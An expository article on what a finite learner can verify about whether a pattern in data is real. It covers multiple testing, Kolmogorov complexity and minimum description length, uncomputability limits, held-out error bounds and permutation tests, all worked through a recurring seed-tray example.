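# What a finite learner can verify about whether a pattern in data is real

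## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Inductive inference means drawing general conclusions from a limited number of observations. Statisticians study it, as do researchers in machine learning and in algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures information by the length of computer programs. In all three fields, a rule that fits the observations may describe something lasting about their source, or it may fit by luck. A *learner* is any procedure, human or machine, that takes a finite sample and returns a rule or model. A *regularity* is a property of data that a rule shorter than the data can describe or exploit. Theorists disagree about when a regularity counts as real, and about how much of the answer a learner with limited data and computing time can check.

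### Twenty labels

A grower has twenty seed trays. She marks each tray "yes" if it sprouted within a week and "no" if not. She also has notes on each tray's soil, watering and distance from the window. Her rule, "trays within two metres of the window sprout", gives the right label for all twenty.

Suppose that nothing in her notes matters and that a fair coin might as well have set each label. If she wrote the rule down before she looked at any tray, it had one chance in two of matching each label, so its chance of matching all twenty was 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. But suppose she had a computer try a million rules built from her notes and report any that matched all twenty labels. If, for simplicity, each rule's twenty answers are an independent random pattern, the expected number of perfect matches is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.95. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^1,000,000,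 or about 61%, so the search would more likely than not find a perfect rule even though there is no pattern.

So the same twenty labels and the same rule are strong evidence in one case and almost none in the other, and she cannot tell from the labels which case she is in. The 61% figure depends on the rules being independent. If no two of the million rules gave the same answers on all twenty trays, they would cover 1,000,000 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings, and the chance of a perfect fit would be 95%. If most of the rules were near-copies, the chance would be much lower.

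In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture from his Caltech machine-learning course, Abu-Mostafa (2012) uses coins for the same purpose. One fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of landing heads ten times in a row. If you toss a thousand fair coins ten times each, the chance that at least one lands heads every time is a little over 60%. He calls checking a single fixed rule "verification" and contrasts it with learning, which has to choose among many rules.

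### Terms

The twenty trays are the *sample*. The *source* is the process that supplies the cases, which here means the greenhouse, with its seeds and season, and all the trays it could produce. Draws from a source are *independent* when the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. Trays sown from twenty separate seed packets might be independent. If she had split ten packets across two trays each, and packet-mates always sprouted or failed together, the data would amount to ten coin flips, not twenty. A fixed rule that gave packet-mates the same label would then fit all twenty trays by luck about once in a thousand tries.

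Learning theory usually assumes that data are drawn independently from one unchanging source (the "i.i.d. assumption", for independent and identically distributed). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adopts this assumption but warns that real populations change over time and can be hard to define. It gives the example of taking a random sample of spoken English sentences.

A *hypothesis class* is the set of rules from which a learner chooses. The class had one rule when the grower committed to a rule beforehand, and a million when the computer searched. *Training error* is the share of the sample that the chosen rule gets wrong, which was zero in her case. *Population error* is the share it would get wrong over all cases from the source. If coin flips set the labels, every rule has a population error of 50%, even one with no training error.

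The difference between the two goes by the name of the generalisation gap, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* writes population error as an identity:

population error = training error + (population error − training error)

This is mathematically trivial, but it is useful because the learner can compute the training error from the sample and cannot compute the gap in brackets. A small gap does not make a rule good. When the labels are coin flips, the rule "every tray sprouts" is worthless, yet its gap is small because its error is near 50% in both the sample and the population. *Held-out data* are cases that the learner keeps out of training and uses only to test the finished model. For example, the learner could test a rule on twenty more trays, and a rule that had fitted the first twenty by luck would get about ten of the new ones right.

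A *null hypothesis* is a description of how the data would look if only chance were at work, for instance "a fair coin set each label, independently of the others". A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is about one in a million for the rule that the grower chose beforehand, but about 61% for the best of a million independent rules. The American Statistical Association asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, and warns against reading a p-value as the probability that chance alone produced the data (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*).

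Those two quantities can be far apart. If one of every ten million rules a grower might write down in advance is true and the rest are worthless, about nine or ten of the worthless ones will fit all twenty labels by chance. So although a worthless rule has only about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting, a rule that fits is still far more likely to be worthless than true.

Sources differ on which assumptions the null hypothesis includes. The Association's statement distinguishes it from the "underlying assumptions" of the calculation. Stark (2016), in *The Value of p-Values*, objects that the null hypothesis is the complete set of assumptions behind the p-value, so in the greenhouse it includes independence as well as fair coins. His usage is safer, because a tiny p-value is evidence against the assumptions as a whole and does not show which one is false. Suppose that 80% of trays sprout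 wherever they stand. The rule "every tray sprouts" then fits twenty trays with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, which is about twelve thousand times the probability under fair coins. A perfect fit would be good reason to reject the fair-coin hypothesis, even though the trays' position has no effect on whether they sprout.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A short loop can print twenty thousand labels that alternate between yes and no, but twenty thousand coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the list. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that the choice of programming language shifts K by a constant, so the theory is meaningful only for strings of growing length. A list of twenty labels is too short for its complexity to mean much.

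### Four claims that "the pattern is real" can make

When the grower says her pattern is real, she may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

She may mean only that the data would be very improbable under a stated null hypothesis. This is the *non-randomness claim*. To support it, she needs a fully specified null hypothesis and an accurate count of all the rules she tried. She doesn't need new trays. The claim is modest, since Wasserstein and Lazar note that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. With a million trays, a rule that was right 51% of the time would be twenty standard deviations above the result expected from fair coin flips, but nearly useless for deciding where to put the next tray.

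The *fitted-model claim* is that this particular trained model will do well on new cases from the same source. In the greenhouse, it is the claim that the window rule has a low population error. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, describe it as easy to evaluate if a large enough held-out set is available. The grower fixes her rule, then tests it on trays she did not use to choose it. How she found the rule doesn't matter at this point, because she is testing a single fixed rule. She still has to assume that the test trays come from the same source as the ones she will care about later.

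The *procedure claim* is that her procedure for finding rules would do well if someone ran it again on a fresh sample of the same size. Luo and Barber complain that researchers treat this claim and the fitted-model claim as interchangeable. For example, a paper may state that logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes) performs well on a problem, and support this by testing one fitted model. The procedure's error is the average population error of the models it would return, taken over all the samples of that size that the source might have supplied.

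A procedure's average error can differ greatly from the error of a particular rule it returns. Suppose the computer search returns an excellent rule, with 5% error, in one run out of ten, and a rule no better than a coin flip in the other nine. The procedure's error is then 45.5%. If the grower happens to hold the excellent rule, the fitted-model claim is true of it and the procedure claim is false. Which claim matters depends on the task. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) observe in *Cross-validation* that someone about to deploy a model wants to know that model's error, while a researcher comparing methods may want the average.

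The procedure claim also takes much more data to support. The direct way is to run the procedure on many separate samples, and a hundred runs on twenty trays each use two thousand trays before any testing starts. Luo and Barber prove that if we can run the procedure but cannot analyse how it works, any test of the claim has little power unless the available data are many times larger than the training sample in question. Cross-validation, which trains and tests repeatedly on different splits of one data set, estimates roughly the right quantity, but the estimate can be too noisy to certify the claim. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over fresh training sets better than it estimates the error of the model at hand.

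The most ambitious of the four is the *rule claim*, that the model has learned the rule behind the data and so stays right wherever that rule holds. Suppose warmth makes seeds sprout, and a greenhouse has a heating pipe under its window. Distance from the window then predicts sprouting as well as temperature does, and held-out trays from the same benches will confirm the window rule as long as the pipe stays where it is. In a greenhouse with the pipe along the back wall, the window rule fails, while the rule that warm trays sprout still works. This kind of difference between the source of the training data and the source of later cases is called a *distribution shift*.

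*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately even for solar systems absent from its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a small data set of gravitational forces. The forces it predicted implied a law of gravitation that did not resemble Newton's, and the implied law changed with the slice of data. The orbit predictor was excellent by the standard of the fitted-model claim. Supporting the rule claim requires cases on which the candidate rules disagree. Finding those cases requires some idea of which rival rules are worth telling apart, and the sample does not supply it.

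### Four views and three questions

These claims rest on four views of what makes a regularity real. On the compression view, a regularity is anything that allows a shorter description of the data. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) even equates learning with finding such descriptions. On the prediction view, a regularity is real if a rule that uses it keeps working on cases the learner has not yet seen.

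The prior-assumptions view holds that data alone never settle whether a pattern is real. Its proponents usually cite the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, no learner does better than any other on average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) reply that a learner can still be justified relative to the assumptions someone gives it.

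On the computing-power view, whether data have structure depends on the observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *pseudorandom* data, which a short program produces but which no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Such data are noise to an observer who has ordinary computing resources and doesn't know the program's secret starting value, though the same observer could find the pattern with unlimited time.

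We can judge a list of labels that alternates for twenty thousand entries without choosing among these views. The views differ on harder questions, starting with how much the evidence weakens when a learner searches through many rules or reuses data. Naming one rule out of a million takes about twenty bits, as many as writing out the twenty labels, so on the compression view the grower's search has already cancelled the gain. On the prediction view, she can search as widely as she likes, provided she doesn't repeatedly reuse the held-out trays.

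They also disagree about whether training data alone can rule out *memorisation*, which is storing the training cases instead of a rule that covers them. A table of the twenty trays and their labels has zero training error. An *overparameterised* learner has a hypothesis class so rich that the sample cannot single out a good rule, and it may be able to represent many such tables. A defender of the compression view can answer that a rule much shorter than the labels cannot be a table of them. A defender of the prior-assumptions view will ask why short rules should work on new trays.

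Another question is whether good prediction shows that a model has learned the rule. On a strict prediction view, there is little left to ask about the window rule once its population error is known to be low. On the computing-power view, the underlying rule may not be the useful thing to learn. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple instructions. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid exactly by running the instructions, but a limited observer has more use for the shapes that form and travel across the grid, which aren't part of the instructions.

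## Regularity as compressibility

According to the compression view, data contain a regularity when they have a description shorter than themselves. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this view independently in the 1960s and, as Grünwald and Vitányi note, with different motivations. Jorma Rissanen later turned it into a practical statistical method, the minimum description length principle.

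The best argument for the view is its generality. Someone who tests for trends and cycles will still miss labels that spell out the prime numbers in binary. Kolmogorov complexity covers every pattern that a program can use to shorten a string's description, including those nobody has thought of. It ignores the patterns that every long string must contain, because they don't make the description shorter. It also applies to a single string and doesn't require a theory of where the string came from.

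Mathematicians reached the same concept in other ways when they tried to define an endless sequence of bits with no pattern. Per Martin-Löf required the sequence to pass every statistical test that a computer can carry out. Claus-Peter Schnorr required that no gambler with a computable betting system could win without limit against it. The compression definition requires that no program shorten any opening stretch of the sequence by more than some fixed number of bits. Zenil (2013), in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*, reviews the results that connect these definitions and takes their agreement as a sign that they capture something objective. However, the agreement concerns infinite sequences, and a learner only ever has finite data.

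In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a string has a pattern if there is a more efficient way to describe it than bit by bit. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, point out that scientists mostly study partial patterns. For example, geneticists map stretches of DNA that are rich in one particular pair of bases. The map carries information about the genome, but not enough to reconstruct it. James Ladyman and Don Ross had proposed to count as real only the patterns that a full description of the data needs. Suñé and Martínez show that this definition wrongly admits real patterns padded with noise. They fix it by excluding any pattern if a simpler one carries the same information about the data.

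They also concede that any random string becomes a real pattern in a data set made by writing that string out twice. So the definition is interesting only for data that come from the world, and they leave open which data count as such. In this literature, calling a pattern "real" is a modest claim, and Dennett declined to say whether his account was a kind of realism.

### The counting bound

A theorem supports the compression view. If fair coin flips produce a string of n bits, the probability that its Kolmogorov complexity is n − c or less is at most 2⁻ᶜ. The proof works by counting self-delimiting programs. The computer can tell where each of these programs ends, so no complete program is the beginning of another.

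1. Feed the computer coin flips in place of a program. The chance that it reads one particular program of length m is 2⁻ᵐ. No run of flips can yield two different programs, because neither is the beginning of the other. The chances for all programs therefore add up to at most 1.
2. Each program of n − c bits or fewer takes up at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁾ of that total, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of them.
3. A program prints at most one string, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ strings have a complexity of n − c or less.
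4. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and fair coins make them equally likely. The probability of getting one of the compressible strings is at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ ÷ 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᶜ.

Suppose a 970-bit program prints a 1,000-bit string. The probability that coin flips would produce a string with a program that short is at most 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. Finzi and colleagues therefore use n − K(x), the string's length minus the length of its shortest program, as a test statistic for the hypothesis that the string came from fair coin flips.

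It doesn't matter how long this person searched for the program, because the bound covers every program of up to 970 bits at once and so already allows for an exhaustive search. The grower in the greenhouse had to know how many rules her computer had tried, but here the length of the program accounts for the search.

A learner can use the bound without knowing K(x). Grünwald and Vitányi stress that the counting argument works for every lossless code. An ordinary compression program such as gzip will do. If it shortens a string by 30 bits, the same one-in-a-billion figure applies.

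The argument extends to labels that come with notes. The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Suppose the grower now has 1,000 trays, and one of her million rules gets every label right. Given her notes, she can describe the labels by naming the rule, which takes about 20 bits, plus a fixed instruction to apply it. This description is nearly 980 bits shorter than a list of the labels, whereas with twenty trays naming the rule saved nothing.

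Most useful rules make mistakes, and Rissanen's principle handles these by charging for them. Among the candidate models H, it picks the one with the smallest total

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the second term is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. Roughly, the first part holds the rule and the second holds the noise. Here are three ways to describe the same 1,000 labels. The correction costs about 10 bits for the number of errors, plus enough bits to pick out which labels are wrong.

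| Description | Bits for the rule | Errors | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window rule | 20 | 100 | 475 | 495 |
| More detailed rule | 400 | 20 | 148 | 548 |
| Full list of labels | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1,010 |

The principle picks the window rule, although that rule makes five times as many errors as the detailed rule. The full list makes no errors but doesn't compress the data. In practice, statisticians apply the principle to a limited set of models. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* (Adriaans and Vitányi, 2009) shows that a learner searching over all programs may keep finding shorter total descriptions without knowing when it has reached the shortest. The model that gives the shortest total fits the data almost as well as possible, but a shorter total found along the way doesn't guarantee a better fit.

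### Fixing the description language

The counting bound holds for any description language chosen independently of the data. Otherwise, you could look at a 1,000-bit string, invent a language in which the single bit 1 means "print that string", and claim to have saved 999 bits. Coin flips would produce that string with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but you chose the language after seeing the string, and you could have done the same for any other string.

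People who use Python or gzip are mostly safe from tailoring the language to their data, because the language existed first. If the grower tries sixteen compressors and reports the best result, she should subtract four bits from her saving, since sixteen chances make a lucky result up to sixteen times as likely.

The value of K(x) still depends on the choice of language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that depends only on the languages, not on the string. The proof uses a translator, such as a program in the language LISP that can run Java programs. Putting this translator in front of the shortest Java program that prints x gives a LISP program that prints x, so the LISP complexity of x exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. The same argument works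 in the other direction.

The constant can be large. Zenil puts the length of a typical universal machine, a device that can run any program, in the hundreds to thousands of bits. Suppose the constant for two languages is 1,000 bits. A million-bit string that compresses by half in one language compresses by nearly half in the other. But a 1,000-bit string that can be shortened by 30 bits in one language may not be compressible at all in the other. Although the 30-bit saving depends on the language, it is still valid evidence against coin flips for someone who had already chosen the first language.

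The choice of description language matters most for very short strings. Changing the language can reverse which of two ten-bit strings counts as more random, although Finzi and colleagues write that there is an objective sense in which 1001011100 is more random than 0101010101. Suñé and Martínez report one remedy, which is to require a small universal machine. This leaves little room to hide the data in the language, but it requires an agreed measure of smallness.

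Zenil and his collaborators tried to estimate the complexity of short strings by running many small Turing machines (very simple idealised computers) and counting how often each string came out. They relied on a theorem that links the probability that a random program outputs a string to the string's complexity, up to a constant. In *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) objects that this constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities in the experiments are below about 20 bits. He judges the method, as it stands, suggestive but impossible to prove correct.

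### Why nobody can certify the absence of regularity

A short program is easy to check once someone has found it. You run it, compare its output with the data and count its bits. It doesn't need to be the shortest program.

You learn much less from failing to find a short program than from finding one. Gzip compresses the first million binary digits of π no better than it compresses coin flips, but a short program prints them. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) lists pseudorandom and chaotic patterns among those that standard compressors cannot handle.

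Given unlimited time, you could approach K(x) from above. In the procedure Vitányi describes, you run every program up to slightly longer than x for t steps each, record the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted, then increase t and repeat. This estimate never goes up and eventually reaches K(x), but you can't tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may either print x and halt or run forever.

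No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If a 10,000-bit program could, a larger program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. The larger program would contain the original 10,000 bits, about forty more to write the number one million in self-delimiting form, and some for the loop. So a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the 10,000-bit program cannot exist.

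Researchers have also studied easier goals than computing a string's complexity exactly. An n-bit string has roughly n possible values for its complexity, and Bauwens and Zimand note in *Linear list-approximation for short programs* (2013) that no algorithm can reliably narrow these down to a much shorter list. *Approximating Kolmogorov complexity function* (2019) proves that no algorithm can always give an answer and be wrong on only a vanishing share of strings. It is possible, however, to compute a fairly short list of programs that is sure to include a nearly shortest one for a given string. Vitányi reports that the list's length grows with the square of the string's length. But some programs on the list may never halt, so we can't choose one by running them all to the end.

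Chaitin's theorem limits our ability to prove that a particular string has no short description. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check proofs. For any such system that proves only true statements, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x.

The proof, like the previous one, uses a program. This program lists the system's proofs in order of length, stops at the first one that establishes "K(x) is greater than L" for some string x, and prints that x. It has to contain a description of the system and the number L. Writing L takes only about 2 log₂ L bits, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and prints x, so x has a description shorter than L bits and the statement is false. But the system proves only true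 statements, so there is no such proof.

Finzi and colleagues report that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. By the counting bound, fewer than one in a billion million-bit strings have a complexity of 999,970 or less. Nearly all million-bit strings therefore have a complexity far above L, but the system cannot confirm this for any of them. Someone who has flipped a fair coin a million times can still be almost certain that the result is incompressible, because she knows the coin is fair, which no one could learn from the bits alone.

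The same trick shows why no computable test detects every computable regularity. Suppose a test always returns an answer and flags every string with a description less than half as long as the string. A useful test must leave some strings of each length unflagged, since otherwise it would flag every sequence of coin flips. A program can then take a number n, go through the n-bit strings in order, and print the first one the test leaves unflagged. For large n, the program and n together take up far fewer than n/2 bits, so the output is highly regular even though the test doesn't flag it.

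As Zenil summarises it, universality implies uncomputability. A computable test can detect a particular regularity, such as consecutive primes in every fifth place. But a finite collection of such tests amounts to one larger computable test, so it still misses some regularity.

### Living with uncomputability

Kolmogorov complexity can help certify regularity even though it is uncomputable. Any fixed compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), and coin flips rarely compress, so uncomputability leads to missed patterns but not to false alarms. Critics who conclude that Kolmogorov complexity is of no practical use have a stronger case when the claim is that the data have little structure.

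*A safe approximation for Kolmogorov complexity* (2014), by Peter Bloem and colleagues, assumes that the source of the data belongs to a specified class of models. Under this assumption, it constructs a computable function κ that approximates the Kolmogorov complexity K, and proves that the probability of an error larger than k bits shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The slides on the result by Bloem, Mota and colleagues, *A safe & computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity*, build κ from a weighted average of all the models in the class. If the average assigns the string x a probability m(x), then κ(x) = −log₂ m(x). If κ(x) exceeds K(x) by k bits or more, then m(x) is at most 2⁻ᵏ × 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾. The terms 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ add up to at most 1 over all strings, by the first step of the counting bound, so the average gives such strings a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. If the true source has a weight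 of 1/1,000 in the average, it can make them at most a thousand times likelier, so the chance of overestimating by 30 bits or more is below one in a million.

The averaging is essential because, as Bloem and colleagues show, the length of the shortest program within the class is not a safe estimate. A string may have high probability because many long programs produce it, even if no short program does.

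So if κ gives 995 for a 1,000-bit string, the grower may conclude that K is above 965, with a one-in-a-million risk of this kind of error. This doesn't conflict with Chaitin's theorem, because her conclusion is probabilistic and rests on an assumption about the source. She can't confirm that assumption from the string. If the class contained only simple statistical models and the source was computing digits of π, κ could overestimate K by almost the full length of the string without warning.

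It is also unclear which class to choose, and Vitányi observes that the analysis did not yield concrete model classes. In his own work with compressors, he assumes that natural data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no complicated constructions like π. This assumption is plausible for a source with very limited computing power but poor for software that generates pseudorandom numbers.

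### Whether the shortest rule generalises best

Defenders of the compression view usually do more than certify that a pattern is real. They also recommend the shortest rule that fits, because they expect it to do best on new cases. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that compression is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the best chance of generalising. He would choose the *weakest* rule that fits, meaning the one that excludes the fewest possibilities.

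In Bennett's formal setting, a hypothesis is a set of items from a finite vocabulary. Its length is the number of items in it, and its weakness is the number of permitted statements that contain it. In one example, he builds the statements from six full combinations of items. The hypotheses {z} and {j, k} both fit the data. The first is shorter, but z appears in only two of the six combinations, while j and k appear together in four. Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis has the best chance of carrying over to a larger task.

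The result depends mostly on that condition, because when every task is equally probable, the best hypothesis is simply the one that suits the most tasks. Bennett accepts that another criterion may do better on selected tasks. If short rules govern the world more often than long ones, the shortest hypothesis may well be the better choice. His measure of length also depends on the vocabulary. With a single symbol for "j and k", the two hypotheses would be equally short. This is the problem of language choice again, and the invariance theorem gives no protection in an example with only eleven symbols.

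Bennett also ran small experiments on binary arithmetic, with four bits of input and four of output, so each operation had sixteen cases. A program was given some of the cases and had to recover all sixteen. For addition, the weakest hypothesis succeeded in 11% of trials after six cases and 68% after fourteen, compared with 10% and 24% for the shortest. The difference after six cases is well within the margin of error, but the difference after fourteen is clear. For multiplication after fourteen cases, the weakest succeeded in 46% of trials and the shortest in 21%. These results are a reason not to assume that the shortest formula is best, though they come from two toy problems and one way of measuring length.

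A simpler example suggests that compression isn't necessary for generalisation. A botanist might give the grower an excellent rule that takes a million bits to write down. The rule could never compress the labels of 1,000 trays, but it would still work on new ones. These arguments don't affect the counting bound, which supports the non-randomness claim. Bennett's argument is about which rule to trust on new cases. Learning theorists can derive error bounds from short descriptions, but they have to assume that the new cases come from the same source.

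### What a certificate leaves open

A short description is evidence against one null hypothesis, that the labels are fair coin flips, and many alternatives would explain it. For example, if 80% of trays sprout wherever they stand, twenty thousand labels compress to about 14,400 bits without a rule about position.

The grower can test the better null hypothesis, that each tray sprouts independently with a probability of 80%, by changing the baseline to −log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data. Under that hypothesis, the probability of finding a description at least c bits shorter than this baseline is at most 2⁻ᶜ. The proof is the same sum that Bloem and colleagues use. Her window rule is therefore evidence against this hypothesis only if it brings the total well below 14,400 bits. Even then, she will have shown only that this second hypothesis is false.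 It might be false because trays from the same seed packet stand together and tend to sprout or fail together.

The certificate also applies only to the string already observed. A string of 1,000 perfectly alternating bits followed by 1,000 coin flips has a description of little more than 1,000 bits, so the counting bound firmly rejects the hypothesis that the whole string came from coin flips, even though the pattern stopped halfway. Someone who had seen only the first half would have had a certificate about as strong, but would have mispredicted about half of the next 1,000 bits by expecting the pattern to continue.

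## Regularity as success on new cases

A compression certificate concerns labels the grower already has, but she usually cares more about the next tray. On the prediction view, a regularity is real to the extent that a rule fixed beforehand predicts new cases from the same source. A rule with 5% error has therefore captured more regularity than one with 30% error.

The main strength of the test is that luck in the old data doesn't help a rule pass it. The new trays had no labels when the grower committed to her rule, so neither she nor her computer can have fitted the rule to them. The test also avoids most of what made the compression view hard to apply. It needs no description language, and it requires only counting mistakes, not computing K(x), which nobody can do for every string. It also doesn't matter how long the rule is or how many others she tried first. The botanist's million-bit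 rule, which could never compress the labels of 1,000 trays, may pass easily, and so may a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

### The held-out interval

Suppose the grower fixes the window rule, then sows 1,000 new trays and counts the rule's mistakes. Let R be its population error and r its error on the m test trays. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two are far apart:

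P(|r − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²)

The proof is short, and it shows where each assumption enters.

1. Score each test tray 1 if the rule gets it wrong and 0 if not. The scores are independent, and each has mean R.
2. Pick any number s > 0. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean), the chance that r exceeds R by t or more is at most e^(−smt) times the mean of e^(s × (total score − mR)).
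3. Independence lets us write that mean as a product of m factors, one for each tray. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most e^(s²/8).
4. The chance is therefore at most e^(−smt + ms²/8). Choosing s = 4t turns this into e^(−2mt²). The same argument covers the case where r falls below R, which doubles the total.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 ÷ 2m). For 1,000 trays, this is √(3.689 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.043. If the rule gets 80 of the 1,000 trays wrong, the grower can put its population error between 3.7% and 12.3%. The 95% describes the method. If she kept drawing new test sets, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true error.

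The calculation depends only on the number of test trays, not on the complexity of the rule, and precision improves slowly as that number grows. Twenty trays determine the error to within 30 percentage points, a hundred to within 13.6, and ten thousand to within 1.4. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound for very accurate rules. If a rule makes no mistakes on 1,000 trays, the inequality puts its error below 4.3%. An exact calculation puts it below about 0.3%, because a rule with that error rate would make no mistakes on 1,000 trays only about 5% of the time.

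Step 3 needs scores with known limits. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) cites a theorem by Bahadur and Savage that no method can give a useful confidence interval for a mean without some restriction on the source. Suppose the grower scores mistakes by the money she loses, and one tray in 100,000 carries a disease that would destroy a £10 million crop. The disease costs her £100 per tray on average, but 99% of samples of 1,000 test trays will contain no diseased tray. An error rate avoids this problem because no mistake counts for more than one.

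### What the interval assumes

The test trays must come from the same source as the trays that matter to her later. If someone moves the heating pipe, the interval still describes the greenhouse as it was before the move, and she has to test again.

The test trays must also be independent. If she sows 1,000 trays from 100 seed packets, and trays from the same packet always have the same outcome and the same prediction, then she has only 100 independent cases. Her margin is therefore 13.6 points, rather than the 4.3 she would get by using m = 1,000 in the formula.

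Finally, she can use the test trays only once. If she adjusts the rule after seeing its mistakes and tests it again on the same trays, the rule was not fixed before she saw them, so the first step of the proof no longer holds.

Population error is an average, even when all three conditions hold. If one tray in twenty stands in the north corner, a rule with 5% error might be wrong about every tray there. A defender of the prediction view would tell her to treat the north corner as a separate source and test the rule on trays from it.

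A low error also doesn't show that her notes have anything to do with sprouting, since the rule "every tray sprouts" has a low error when most trays sprout. She could compare the two rules on the same test trays. If she has too few trays to set any aside, she can use a permutation test.

### Shuffling the labels

In a permutation test, the grower trains her classifier (a rule-finder for yes/no labels) on the real data and records its error. She then shuffles the labels randomly among the trays to break any link between labels and notes, retrains from scratch, and records the new error. She might do this 999 times. If b of the shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1) ÷ 1,000.

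The reasoning holds for any classifier. If the labels have no connection with the notes, the real order of the labels is one more random order. The real run is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 runs, so its chance of coming first is 1 in 1,000.

In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) use this test to assess whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data, and note that computational biologists have used it extensively. Golland and Fischl had earlier applied permutation tests to classifiers that sort medical scans into two groups, using few training scans with a great many measurements each.

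The test accounts for the search if she repeats the whole search on every shuffle. Take the computer that tried a million independent rules on twenty trays, and suppose ten of the trays sprouted. About 61% of the shuffles will also produce a perfect rule, so the p-value is about 0.61. If she kept the winning rule and only rescored it on shuffled labels, it would match perfectly about once in 184,756 shuffles, the number of ways to place ten "yes" labels on twenty trays, and she would wrongly think she had overwhelming evidence.

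The null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the notes. Shuffling keeps the number of "yes" labels fixed, so the test accounts for an overall sprouting rate of 80%, which a test against fair coin flips does not. But it treats every order of the labels as equally likely. If trays from the same packet stand together and either all sprout or all fail, shuffling single trays breaks up the packets, and the shuffled data no longer look like what chance would produce. She should shuffle whole packets instead.

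Rejecting this hypothesis supports only the claim that the pattern is not random, and the pattern may still be too weak to be useful. Failing to reject it also proves little, because the classifier may be unable to represent the pattern. For example, if seeds sprout only when it is warm and dry or cold and wet, a classifier that can only separate "yes" from "no" with one straight line may do about as badly on the real labels as on the shuffled ones.

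### Testing the procedure that found the rule

A held-out test of the window rule supports the fitted-model claim about that rule. The procedure claim, that the search would do well again on a fresh sample of the same size, is much harder to support. Luo and Barber work out how much harder it is with what they call *black-box tests*. Such a test can run the procedure any number of times on real, resampled or invented data and examine every model it produces, but it cannot use the procedure's code.

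Let n be the training size, N the number of cases available and E the procedure's average error. The test should approve the procedure if E is below some threshold τ. The requirement is that, for any procedure and any source, it approves a procedure with an error of τ or more with probability at most α. Let W be the error of the worst possible rule. Leaving out a correction that vanishes as N grows, Luo and Barber prove that the chance of approving a procedure that deserves it is at most

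α × [1 + (τ − E) ÷ (W − τ)]^(N/n).

Suppose a procedure always finds a perfect rule from 1,000 trays, half of all trays sprout, and a grower wants to know only whether the procedure beats a coin flip. Then E = 0, τ = 50% and W = 100%, so the expression in square brackets equals 2. At α = 5%, a grower with 1,001 trays has at most about a 10% chance of confirming that the procedure is better than guessing. But a held-out test of one of its rules would need only five new trays to show that the rule beats guessing, because a coin flip gets five labels in a row right only about 3% of the time.

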